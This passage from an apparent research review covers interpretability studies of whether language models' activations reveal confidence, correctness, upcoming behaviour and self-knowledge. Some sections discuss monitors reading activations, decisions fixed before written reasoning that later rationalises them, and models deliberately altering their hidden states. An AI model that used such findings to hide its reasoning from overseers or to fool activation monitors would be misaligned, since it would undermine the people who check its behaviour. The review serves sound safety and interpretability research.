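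Adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question about unfamiliar names, and could make it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced them only slightly, though in one case it led the model to invent facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

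The "unknown" direction worked partly by reducing later layers' attention to the name, which those layers normally use to extract facts about it. The directions came from the version of Gemma trained only to continue text, yet they also controlled refusals in the chat version. Training a model to decline therefore seems to build on a recognition signal that already exists.

The vectors were about twice the size of the activation itself. Random directions of the same strength served as a control, so disruption alone is an unlikely explanation. However, an intervention this strong may exaggerate how much the signal matters in normal use.

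Like the "known entities" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, these directions reflect how familiar an entity is, not how likely the model is to answer correctly. If a model recognizes Obama, the signal gives no basis for declining a question about his birthplace, even if the model is about to answer "Chicago", which is wrong. Using this signal would help a model avoid guesses but do little to prevent association errors, much like the refusal training that Cheang and colleagues tried.

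Ferrando and colleagues found a separate direction that distinguished wrong answers from right ones in an earlier Gemma model, with an AUROC of 0.73. The direction was also active on news text about a fire whose cause was still under investigation, so it may represent the general idea that something is unknown, whether or not that involves the model's own knowledge.

### Does confidence make a model answer or decline?

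Kumaran and colleagues studied declining using confidence instead of recognition. They gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to decline. To make a steering vector for Gemma 3 27B, they took the difference between its average activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred its answer to declining and on 25 where it only slightly preferred its answer. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector should reflect confidence rather than accuracy.

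Without steering, Gemma declined 28.2 percent of 500 new questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 percent, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 percent. The steering vectors were at most 6 percent of the activation's size, far smaller than the ones Ferrando and colleagues used.

Between those two extremes, the share of questions Gemma answered rose from about a third to 93 percent, while the accuracy of those answers fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. By these figures, about half of the additional answers were right, so the questions Gemma declined when pushed towards low confidence were only slightly harder for it than the ones it still answered.

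Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's confidence causes it to answer or decline. They attribute 67 percent of the steering effect to a shift of probability from the fifth option, declining, to the real answers, and 26 percent to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. This analysis is weaker than it looks, because the steering vector came from questions chosen by how much Gemma preferred an answer to the fifth option, so it may partly represent "don't choose option 5". Also, Gemma always chooses the most probable option, so shifting probability away from option 5 is nearly the same as deciding to answer.

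Results from the first round avoid this circularity, because the researchers measured confidence before the model could decline. In GPT-4o, this confidence predicted which questions the model later declined, with an effect about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty or topic. To measure difficulty, the researchers had GPT-4o answer each question 20 times with the options in different orders. These results are correlations, but they suggest that the model doesn't simply decline the types of questions that look hard.

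In another test, the researchers told models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated level. The models declined more often as the level rose, and at any level they declined more often when their earlier confidence had been low. But they didn't follow the instruction literally. GPT-4o declined half the time when its confidence was 80 percent and the required level was only 46 percent. Gemma almost never declined at most levels under the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best.

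The instructions for the fifth option also complicate the results because they included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although every question had one. A model that chose the fifth option may have been judging the options rather than its own knowledge. Consistent with this, Gemma's activations at the end of the question, before the options, contained almost no information about its later confidence.

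In Gemma, this confidence hardly tracked truth. Probes on the activations just before the answer predicted the model's confidence fairly well, but predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59. The activations also contained no further information about correctness that helped predict when Gemma would decline to answer. Kumaran and colleagues infer that internal confidence drives the decision to decline, and that the model has no privileged access to whether it is correct.

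GPT-4o's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUROC of 0.90, but the model followed it only loosely. It got 63.7 percent of the questions right when it had to answer them all, and 69.1 percent of those it chose to answer when it could decline. If it had answered the 43 percent of questions on which it was most confident, that AUROC implies it would have got at least 81 percent of them right, assuming the AUROC was the same on these questions as on the ones used to measure it. An external monitor that applied a simple cut-off to GPT-4o's probabilities would therefore have chosen which questions to answer better than GPT-4o did.

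### Can a correctness signal improve the answer?

A signal that affects whether a model answers could also help improve what it writes. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested this in diffusion language models. These models start with a partly blank text and fill in many positions over several steps, so they can still change a program after a sign of trouble appears.

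The researchers built a correctness direction for each of six diffusion models that write code, using programs that passed their tests and programs that failed. They read the activations on the program itself, so the probe scored the code as the model wrote it rather than predicting success from the question. They compared only attempts at the same problem, to hold difficulty fixed.

Probes could predict correctness from the activations of all six models, with peak AUROCs between about 0.68 and 0.82. DiffuCoder-7B's activations also separated working programs from versions broken by a single small change, such as replacing "<" with "<=", with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.69. But the probe had little advantage over the model's ordinary confidence. In one comparison on DiffuCoder-7B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.842, and a measure based only on the model's output probabilities reached 0.838.

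Miglani and colleagues then added directions to DiffuCoder's activations while it wrote programs for 30 tasks.

| Direction added | Programs that passed | Programs that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 26 |
| Towards passing | 14 | 24 |
| Towards failing | 5 | 16 |
| Random | 15 | 22 |
| Random, reversed | 14 | 24 |
| Trained to favor reference solutions | 5 | 9 |

Pushing towards "passing" didn't help, but ten fewer programs passed after a push towards "failing". An earlier run had the same pattern, with a pass rate of 43 percent without steering, 39 percent after a push towards passing and 30 percent after a push towards failing. Random directions hardly changed the pass rate in either run, so the harm came from the direction of the push, not its size. 30 tasks may be too few to detect a small improvement, and the researchers make no claims about statistical significance.

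Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general signal of correctness isn't detailed enough to fix a program. One program may need "<=" in place of "<" and another a different algorithm, and a single direction averaged over many failures doesn't specify either fix. Later layers might also undo part of the change to the model's activations. They cite two other 2026 studies, one on hallucinations and one on clinical triage, that found similar gaps between detecting errors and correcting them in models that write one token at a time.

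Adding random noise to DiffuCoder's activations lowered the probe's accuracy but left the model's pass rate fairly steady. This supports the same conclusion, since the model could write working code even when the correctness signal was harder to read.

The model may still use the signal. A signal that a program is probably wrong is most useful for deciding whether to revise it, discard it or ask for help. Miglani and colleagues measured only whether the programs passed and compiled, so their results would not show whether the signal influenced those decisions.

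## Do activations show what the model is about to do?

Unlike correctness, behavior such as refusing, choosing option B or replying in three bullet points depends only on the model, its prompt and any random sampling. Researchers can also check it from the text without an answer key. Such behavior is therefore a good place to look for forecasts in activations, if they exist.

### Reading the outcome from the prompt

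In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B explain its reasoning before choosing an answer. They trained linear probes to predict the model's eventual answer from the activation at the last token of the prompt, in layer 18 of 32.

Ashok and May used a probe's prediction only when its probability was above a cut-off. To set the cut-off, they looked for the lowest probability above which at least 90 percent of the probe's predictions matched what the model did on held-out cases. For example, if a probe assigns more than 0.8 to its prediction in 300 of 1,000 held-out cases, and 273 of those predictions (91 percent) match, 0.8 would qualify. Below the cut-off, the model wrote its response as usual. Ashok and May used the same method for several other kinds of behavior.

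| Behavior predicted | Test set | Cases in which the probe made a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Final choice after an explanation | Eight multiple-choice sets | 37% on average |
| Refusing a harmful request | WildJailbreak | 83% |
| Declining an unanswerable question | SelfAware | 44% |
| | KnownUnknown | 15% |
| Following a required JSON format | Three question sets | Over 8% on two, none on the third |
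| Giving a low-confidence answer | The same three sets | About 4% |

When the probes did make a prediction about refusing or declining, it matched the model's behavior more than 90 percent of the time. Predictions about the JSON format matched at least 84 percent of the time. The probes were close to chance at predicting which multiple-choice answers would be wrong. Correctness probes have done better on open factual questions, however.

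Ashok and May also used the probe's confident predictions to skip the written explanation. Across 27 text-classification datasets, this cut computation by 65 percent on average and raised accuracy by about half a percentage point. A probe that perfectly predicted the model's answers would have repeated the model's mistakes, leaving accuracy unchanged. The gain means the probe was right more often than the model when they disagreed. Part of the probe's success therefore probably came from doing the task itself, such as telling a positive review from a negative one, rather than from detecting a choice the model had already made.

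In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which were small neural networks, on prompt activations to predict broader properties of a response, including its length, the number of steps in a math solution and which animal would appear in a story. In four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones, and predictions of the animal beat chance. Probes trained on one set of prompts also worked on another, though less accurately.

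The models were much worse at estimating the length of their own replies when asked. Estimates from versions trained only to continue text had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most chat versions did only slightly better. *Looking Inward* (2024) similarly reports that most models predicted a reply's length or a story's main character no better than always guessing the most common answer would. So this information can be decoded from activations, but models mostly can't report it. It may also mostly reflect the request, since a question about why oceans matter invites a longer reply than one about a date.

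### A cause is not a forecast

Dong and colleagues call their finding "response planning", and Ashok and May describe theirs as models predicting themselves. A successful probe supports the weaker claim that the behavior can be predicted from the activations. Those activations may help cause the behavior without representing a forecast of it, just as pressing a light switch lets an observer predict that the light will come on because it helps turn the light on. If a harmful request produces an activation that makes the model refuse, a probe on that activation will predict the refusal, even if nothing in the model represents refusing as something it is going to do.

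At temperature 0, the prompt and the model's weights determine the whole response, so anyone could in principle predict it from the prompt's activations by running the rest of the model. The probe results are interesting only because a probe does so little computation.

Three conditions would help to separate a forecast from a plan already under way:

- It is present before the computation that settles the action. A forecast of rain exists before the rain starts, whereas pressing a switch starts the process that lights the lamp.
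- It covers actions the model is not now taking. People can often say what they would do if someone offered them a bribe, even though nobody has. For a model, researchers can test this with hypothetical questions about its own behavior.
- Other parts of the model consult it, for example to decide whether to attempt a task at all.

Researchers can also test whether a state is a plan or a forecast by altering it. A model has to use a plan to carry it out, so altering a plan should change the action to match, whereas altering a forecast should change only the decisions that depend on it. A false report of rain, for example, makes people carry umbrellas but doesn't make it rain. If steering the state towards an action produces that action, this is evidence that the state helps cause it, although the state could still be a forecast that the model acts on.

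The two probing studies don't establish any of the three conditions. Their probes read activations before the first word of the response, but the model may have chosen its action by then, since the layers that process the last token of the prompt also produce that first word. The researchers labeled each prompt with what the model did, so they never tested the probes on actions it wasn't taking. Neither study altered the activations to test whether the model uses them, and Dong and colleagues leave that question to future research.

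### Planning a rhyme

Rhymed verse allows a better test, because the first line of a couplet limits how the second can end. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a carrot, ending in "grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how it arrived at "rabbit", the researchers built a substitute model from 30 million learned features, then tested their findings by changing activations in the original model.

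Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases.

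This comes much closer to meeting the three conditions. The features are active several words before the rhyme, they include a word the model doesn't go on to write, and they influence the words in between. But the experiments suggest that the features represent a plan for the current line rather than a prediction of what the model would do in some other situation. Injecting "green" makes the model write "green", and "habit" is another candidate for the same line. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed the features.

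In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They built steering vectors from the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added a vector at a single token. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In four examples, two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93 percent of the effect, which suggests that particular parts of the model retrieve the rhyme as it writes.

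Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in these models. However, the last word of the first line was the only position where steering worked in all of them. A simpler explanation may be that changing the activation at "wing" just changes which word the model rhymes with. Steering also changed words before the rhyme, which shows that the model takes the rhyme into account early, but not that it has already chosen and stored an ending.

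In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested where the model gets the rhyme from. They ran a model on two first lines with different rhymes, copied an activation from one run into the other, and checked which rhyme came out. In the largest model from each of three families, probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. But in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, copying the activation at the line break had almost no effect, while copying the one at the rhyming word usually changed the rhyme.

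Gemma 3 27B was the only model in which the line break came to control the rhyme, at about layer 30. Copying the line break's activation at the best layer produced the other rhyme 63 percent of the time, but the error range is wide (48 to 78 percent) because the test used only five pairs of lines. In the Qwen and Llama models, the signal at the line break may just be a trace of the rhyming word, left there because the line break attends to that word. These models don't seem to use the signal as a plan or a forecast.

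### Choosing an option and choosing its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to pick an option and then write its letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied when each step happens in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They trained probes to identify the winning option in school science questions, using activations from the line break after the last option and from the tokens of "Answer: (", just before the letter.

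They then shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order, without retraining the probes. Suppose the winning option is still first in the list but now has the letter C. In the middle layers, the probe at the end of the list still identified the winning option's position but not its new letter. In the late layers just before the answer, the probe identified the letter C but not the position. Wong and colleagues infer that the models first select the content and later link it to a letter.

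The early signal appears before the model has settled on a letter, as a forecast would. To test whether the signal affects the answer, the researchers edited only the part of the activation that the probe reads, replacing it with the value from a run with a different answer. At the end of the options, this had almost no effect on the letter. The effect rose sharply only at the opening bracket, the last token before the answer.

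The early signal may therefore be a judgment about the options rather than a prediction of what the model will write, which fits the training labels, since they marked the correct option. The model may still use that judgment, because the edit changed only a few directions at one token. The signal at the bracket does control which letter the model writes, but it appears only when the model is about to write that letter. No one has shown that either signal carries information about choices the model isn't currently making.

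### Decisions made before the reasoning

An early decision matters more when a model writes out its reasoning, because the stated reasons may not be what led to the decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) predicted a model's final yes or no from its activation at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", using a direction computed as the difference between average activations. According to *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), which reviews this work, the AUROC was above 0.9 on most tasks, and steering along the same direction flipped more than half of the answers.

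*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov et al., 2026) found that probes could also predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering flipped the decision in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model's written reasoning then often justified the new decision.

These signals come before the reasoning, but not necessarily before the decision. They are probably part of the decision, since steering them changes what the model does. The model already favors an answer when it starts to explain itself, and the probe detects that preference. The written justifications suggest that later steps use the same state, as they would use a plan. The experiments don't test whether the state also covers actions the model isn't considering.

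A probe can also appear to detect a decision when it is only detecting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, had Qwen3.5-4B reason through artificial puzzles with several candidate answers, and analyzed the responses that ended correctly. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, a probe identified it 18 percent of the time, which is chance. Its accuracy rose to 39 percent four tokens before and 86 percent one token before.

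The next test covered places where the model was about to mention a wrong candidate and had not yet mentioned the right one. A probe trained to identify the next candidate was right 97 percent of the time. A probe of the same design, trained to identify the final answer from the same activations, was right 22 percent of the time, against 19 percent for guessing. On these puzzles, the activations mostly reflected what the model was about to write and hardly reflected its final answer.

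Han and colleagues found the opposite when they tested Qwen3 8B on MMLU exam questions, where the final answer was easier to read from the activations than the next candidate. They changed the model, the task and the probe at once, so they can't identify the cause. One plausible reason is that models can often answer exam questions immediately but need written steps for the puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, did no better than chance on the puzzles without written reasoning. If a model hasn't worked out an answer by the end of the prompt, a probe can't detect one there.

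### How far ahead do the signals reach?

In ordinary text, activations carry little information about a particular word more than a few tokens ahead. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the token a model would write at various distances ahead. At eight tokens, the probes did about as well as a predictor based only on how common each token was. Rhyming words were also about eight tokens past the line break on average, so the rhyme probes succeeded because the first line had already narrowed the choice of words.

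Probes can predict a refusal or the answer to an easy question much further ahead because the prompt largely determines the output. Even so, Ashok and May found that their probes were less accurate when the model's output was longer, and close to chance when applied to only the first quarter of a question.

Dong and colleagues found that probe accuracy was high at the start of a response, fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. They suggest that models begin with an overall plan and then focus on individual words. But they tested later positions with probes trained on prompt activations, so the information may have changed form in the middle rather than weakened.

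In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model reasoned about whether to act or abstain, and probes on its activations predicted the decision well only at the end of the reasoning. A quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, the probes had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.68, about the same as the 0.63 for a predictor using text alone. At the end, the AUROC was 0.976, but by then the written reasoning may have contained the decision. A monitor could still block the action at that point, but reading the activations earlier would have given almost no extra warning.

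## Do models predict their own behavior better than other models do?

If a model has privileged access to its own behavior, it should predict that behavior better than other models can. Researchers test this by asking a model to predict replies it hasn't written, then comparing its predictions with those of a second model trained on the first model's past behavior.

Differences in knowledge confound this comparison less for behavior than for correctness. A model that knows more can better judge whether another model's answers are correct, but knowing more about animals hardly helps it predict which animal the other model would add to a list.

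### Asking about a reply the model has not given

The standard test comes from *Looking Inward*, a 2024 paper by Felix Binder and colleagues. They took short prompts, such as a list of three countries to continue, and asked a model what the second character of its reply would be if it received each prompt. They then gave the model the prompt itself in a separate conversation. If it replied "China", the correct prediction was "h".

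The researchers asked about a property of the reply because a model can answer "What would your reply be?" simply by replying. Other questions asked whether the next number in a sequence would be even, or whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without written reasoning, so they couldn't write out the reply first.

Before any fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of hypothetical questions about its own behavior, with its actual behavior as the correct answer. They trained on six sets of prompts and tested on six others, but asked about the same properties of the model's responses in both. For example, a model might be trained to predict the second character of its continuations of Wikipedia sentences, then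 be asked the same question about lists of animals. GPT-4o's accuracy on the new sets rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

That improvement doesn't show privileged access, because 30,000 examples of a model's behavior would help any model predict it. So the researchers also trained GPT-4o on the examples of Llama 3.1 70B's behavior, and Llama on the examples of GPT-4o's. Each model trained to predict the other got the same number and mix of examples as the model it was predicting.

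| Model predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o is more capable than Llama, yet it predicted Llama's behavior much less accurately than Llama did. Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model could, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. Averaged over the two models, self-prediction was right about 49 percent of the time and cross-prediction about 34 percent. When Xiao and colleagues had models predict their own correctness, the average difference between self-prediction and cross-prediction was close to zero. GPT-4 also predicted itself best, but GPT-3.5's lead in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

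### Simpler explanations

GPT-4o's predictions of Llama's behavior leveled off at 35.2 percent accuracy after about 10,000 examples, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain why Llama predicted itself better. Simple habits, such as repeating the last item of a list, probably don't explain Llama's advantage either, because another capable model could have learned them from the examples.

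Fine-tuning could have made the models easier to predict. To check, the researchers resampled the prompts so that replies varied about as much after fine-tuning as before, and the results held. Fine-tuning also changes a model's behavior slightly, so they trained the other model on the behavior of the already fine-tuned model, which, if anything, favors the other model.

The models' probabilities are harder to explain as something learned from the training examples. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. A perfectly calibrated prediction of the second character would give "a" a probability of 70 percent and "e" 30 percent. The training examples included only the model's most likely reply to each prompt, so they didn't show how often it gave each reply.

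On one such task, Llama's predicted frequencies were off by an average of 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 after training on its own behavior. Cross-prediction training reduced the error only to 21.3 points. Llama improved less on other properties, but GPT-4o improved by similar amounts across several of them.

After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behavior, the researchers also changed that behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ordinary prompts, with no hypothetical questions among them. This changed how GPT-4o replied to other prompts too. On those prompts, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent.

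A model that had only memorized facts about its old behavior would have kept predicting that behavior, so the researchers consider the change in predictions indirect evidence of introspection. They argue that another model trained on the same 1,000 replies would probably not have changed in the same way, and so could not have used its own behavior to predict the first model's new behavior.

### How a model could predict its own reply

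*Looking Inward* proposes that the models simulate themselves. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of its reply to the prompt "Near the summits of Mount". Its middle layers may compute the next word, "Fuji", much as they would for the plain prompt. Later layers would then extract the second character, "u", and the model would write only that. Another model using the same method would rely on its own continuation, so if that were "Everest", it would answer "v".

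On this account, a model predicts its reply by running the process that would produce it and using the result before writing anything, so it needs no stored description of itself. The researchers didn't test for this process inside a model, but it would explain the calibration result, since a model that simulates its reply would also have the probabilities of the alternatives. It would also explain why GPT-4o's predictions followed the change in its behavior.

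Self-simulation is also consistent with some of the failures. A one-word reply takes a single pass through the layers, whereas a movie review takes hundreds. The models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a review they would write, or the length of a reply. GPT-4o couldn't predict even the third word of a reply, perhaps because it would have to simulate the first two words first.

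The advantage in self-prediction disappeared for sycophancy, which was tested by asking whether hints or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway a model's answer. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 percent, both well above the 50 percent expected from guessing. A model probably changes its answer more often on questions it finds hard, and GPT-4o can estimate how hard a question is without access to Llama.

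The training did not produce general self-knowledge either. The trained models improved at predicting their own tokens, a test that closely resembles the training task, but they did not improve consistently on other tests of knowledge about themselves and their situation. They were also no better at coordinating with a copy of themselves, which should be easy for a model that can predict what its copy will do.

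### Resemblance or access?

A model could predict itself best simply because it resembles itself more than any other model does. Suppose model A works out its own reply and uses that as its prediction for every model, including itself. If its replies match B's 40 percent of the time and C's 70 percent of the time, this same method will score 40 percent on B, 70 percent on C and 100 percent on A itself.

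Some evidence supports this objection. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald that tested models' reports of their own judgments about language. The study found that similarity between models largely explained why a model's reports matched its own judgments better than other models' judgments.

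In both the self-simulation account and the similarity objection, the model works out its own reply, so they differ mainly over whether that counts as self-knowledge. Testing a model against a close relative could help decide between them. If researchers trained two copies of a model slightly differently and each predicted the other almost as well as itself, the advantage in self-prediction would depend on resemblance. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies, so comparing them can't settle this.

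A model might also gain an advantage from its own concepts, without simulating anything. Llama's behavior follows its own way of grouping prompts. A pattern in its replies may therefore be simple in Llama's concepts but complicated in GPT-4o's, so Llama would learn it from fewer examples and apply it better to new prompts. Extra examples from the same six sets might not help GPT-4o learn such a pattern, so the plateau at 35.2 percent doesn't rule out this explanation. It fits the calibration result less well, because the training examples contained no probabilities for either model to learn.

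The definition of privileged access by Song and colleagues allows an outsider as much computation as the model uses. Anyone who can prompt Llama at temperature 0 can run the plain prompt and read off the second character. This takes about as much computation as asking the hypothetical question and always gives the right answer, while Llama's own prediction is right about half the time. On a strict reading of the definition, Llama's self-prediction therefore doesn't qualify as privileged access, although Song and colleagues cite *Looking Inward* as evidence of privileged self-access.

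### Judging one's own temperature

Song and colleagues designed their temperature experiment in response to Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, who had asked a model to write a short sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature was high or low. Comşa and Shanahan counted an accurate answer as introspection if the temperature setting had caused it.

Song and colleagues compare this to showing someone a thermometer that recorded their temperature while they slept. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else who read the thermometer could report the same thing.

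To find out what the models based their temperature reports on, the researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual sentence, a crazy one, or one with no style instruction. Each sentence was about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft). The researchers tested 21 temperatures between 0 and 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

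Neither the models nor the outsiders did better than guessing at judging the temperature setting. This result may not apply to other behavior. Temperature takes effect after the last layer, when the program uses the model's scores to choose a word, so the activations that produce those scores don't contain the setting. A model could detect it only afterwards, from having written words to which it had assigned low probabilities. Outsiders don't have access to those probabilities, but the models didn't seem to use them.

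### Would an edit change the behavior?

The questions in *Looking Inward* have little practical use, since anyone can run the prompt and see what the model does. Explaining why a model did something would be a more useful skill. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested a checkable part of that skill, which is predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the behavior.

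The researchers began with real user conversations and looked for odd behavior. For example, when asked to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 replies. An investigator model identified the parameter names as a possible cause and changed them to "a" and "b", after which the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies. The researchers turned such experiments into true-or-false claims, such as that renaming the parameters would change the description of the range. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15.

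To test for privileged access, researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 claims about their own behavior, and a separate copy of each on the same number of claims about the other model. The predictors could read the original conversation. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new claims about each model, neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did.

All four predictors matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either target and only read the conversation. Most of what they had learned therefore seems to be information that a capable reader could work out from the text.

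Opus's predictions did not improve when the researchers also gave it tools that describe a target model's activations. The descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behavior. But when the researchers examined one tool's output, they found a statement that the first caused the second for only 0.6 percent of the claims in which the edit did change the behavior. The activations may contain causal information that these tools can't extract, so this doesn't show that the model lacks it.

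Training could also have hidden a private signal by changing the model. The claims described Qwen before fine-tuning, so if the fine-tuned Qwen examined itself, it was examining a slightly different model. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained Qwen with a penalty that kept its ordinary behavior almost unchanged. Its predictions didn't improve, which makes this explanation less likely.

### Why do the results differ?

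Karvonen and colleagues cite a conflicting result by Belinda Li and colleagues, who found privileged access using the same two models. Li's team used a narrower task, in which a model predicts whether its answer would change if a hint, such as a suggested answer, were removed from the prompt. According to Atkinson and colleagues, Li's team also found that models needed much less data to learn to explain themselves than other models needed to learn to explain them.

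Karvonen and colleagues suggest two explanations. The effect may be fragile, since *Looking Inward* found no advantage for self-prediction on a similar task with a different pair of models. Or a varied task may need more data, because a predictor must learn the target's general habits before it can benefit from a private signal, and there are fewer habits to learn in the task with hints.

The amount of data can't be the whole explanation. *Looking Inward* found a large lead with 30,000 examples, not many more than the 23,944 in the test of edits. The models in *Looking Inward* were much larger, which might matter if predicting oneself takes several internal steps. But larger models had no lead on sycophancy, and Li and colleagues found a lead with models of 8 billion parameters.

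Another possible explanation is how much a model would have to simulate.

| Test | What the model would have to simulate | Lead of self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| *Looking Inward*, short replies | The start of one reply | 13 to 17 points |
| *Looking Inward*, sycophancy | An answer and its reaction to pressure | None (2 points behind) |
| Li and colleagues, hints | An answer without the hint | Yes |
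| Karvonen and colleagues, edits | How often a behavior appears in many full replies | None |

If self-prediction works by simulation, it should help with the start of a reply and fail for edits whose effects appear only across many long replies. A model could also simulate the answer it would give without a hint, if that answer is short. The sycophancy result fits this explanation less well, because the model's final answer there may be just as short. The length of the simulation therefore explains only part of the pattern. Some of the results may conflict because the effect is weak and depends on the models and prompts.

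Researchers could test whether simulation explains a model's lead in predicting its own behavior by lengthening the replies while keeping the models and the amount of training data fixed. If it does, the lead should shrink as the relevant word moves further from the start of the reply. There is no particular reason to expect length to matter if the lead comes from the model's own concepts.

### Reports that bypass the state they describe

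A model can report its internal state accurately without the report depending on that state. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, using internal values they could measure exactly. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to report a single neuron's activation at a particular token. On new text, its reports correlated strongly with the true activations.

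They then replaced the neuron's value with another number while the model was running. A model that reads the neuron should report the new number. The reports did follow the replacement for neurons in early layers and tokens near the question, with correlations of up to 0.86, but mostly didn't for neurons in late layers. The model had learned to estimate the value from other information, such as the words in the text, which normally determine it. The researchers call this "causal bypass".

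The same problem could affect any self-prediction test that measures only accuracy. Llama might predict whether it will give way to pressure by judging how hard the question is, without using any information from the process that makes it give way. Comparing Llama's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about Llama helps, but the other model can be less accurate for other reasons, such as having different concepts.

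Tang and colleagues largely fixed the problem by also training the model to report replaced values. Its reports then followed the replacements far more often and became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The model could report neurons from its training at new positions in a text, but it could not report neurons or layers that were missing from its training.

In another version, training could change how the model answered the question but not how it processed the text containing the neuron. The model's reports of replaced values then stayed at chance accuracy. So the model may be unable to report some of its internal signals until training connects them to its output, even though it uses those signals all the time.

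### Noticing a change from outside

Lindsey's concept injection tests also check whether a model's report depends on its internal state. When Lindsey chose a suitable layer and strength for the injection, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time, and other models did so less often.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to self-prediction because it concerns what a model meant to say. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When he also injected a "bread" vector into the model's activations from before that reply, it accepted the word as intentional. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether it produced a word. However, this is a judgment about a past action, and the word was already visible in the conversation.

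Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for the parts of a model that produce such reports. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens, or nowhere, and asked the model where it was. Three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right token in 44 to 66 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for guessing. These figures are for concepts selected because the models located them well. With no injection, the models answered "none" 63 to 89 percent of the time.

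In each model, changing the output of 32 attention heads, or 3 to 4 percent of the total, affected whether the model reported an injection. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position it reported. When the researchers redirected the attention of these later heads to a different token, the models most often reported the new position. The text was the same in every case, so the reports depend on what happens inside the model.

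Singh and colleagues would object that the model may only be detecting that something is unusual. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change counts as introspective access if the report depends on the change, doesn't rely on earlier output, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. Even if so, the ability may not extend to ordinary states. Tang and colleagues found that their models used overlapping but different sets of attention heads to report natural and replaced values, so a circuit for reporting injected changes may explain only part of how a model reports its ordinary states.

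### Can a model change a hidden state on purpose?

If models could read their own states well, they might also learn to control them. *In-Context Neurofeedback* tested this in September 2026. Its method comes from brain research, where people watch a score that depends on their brain activity and try to raise it without being told how.

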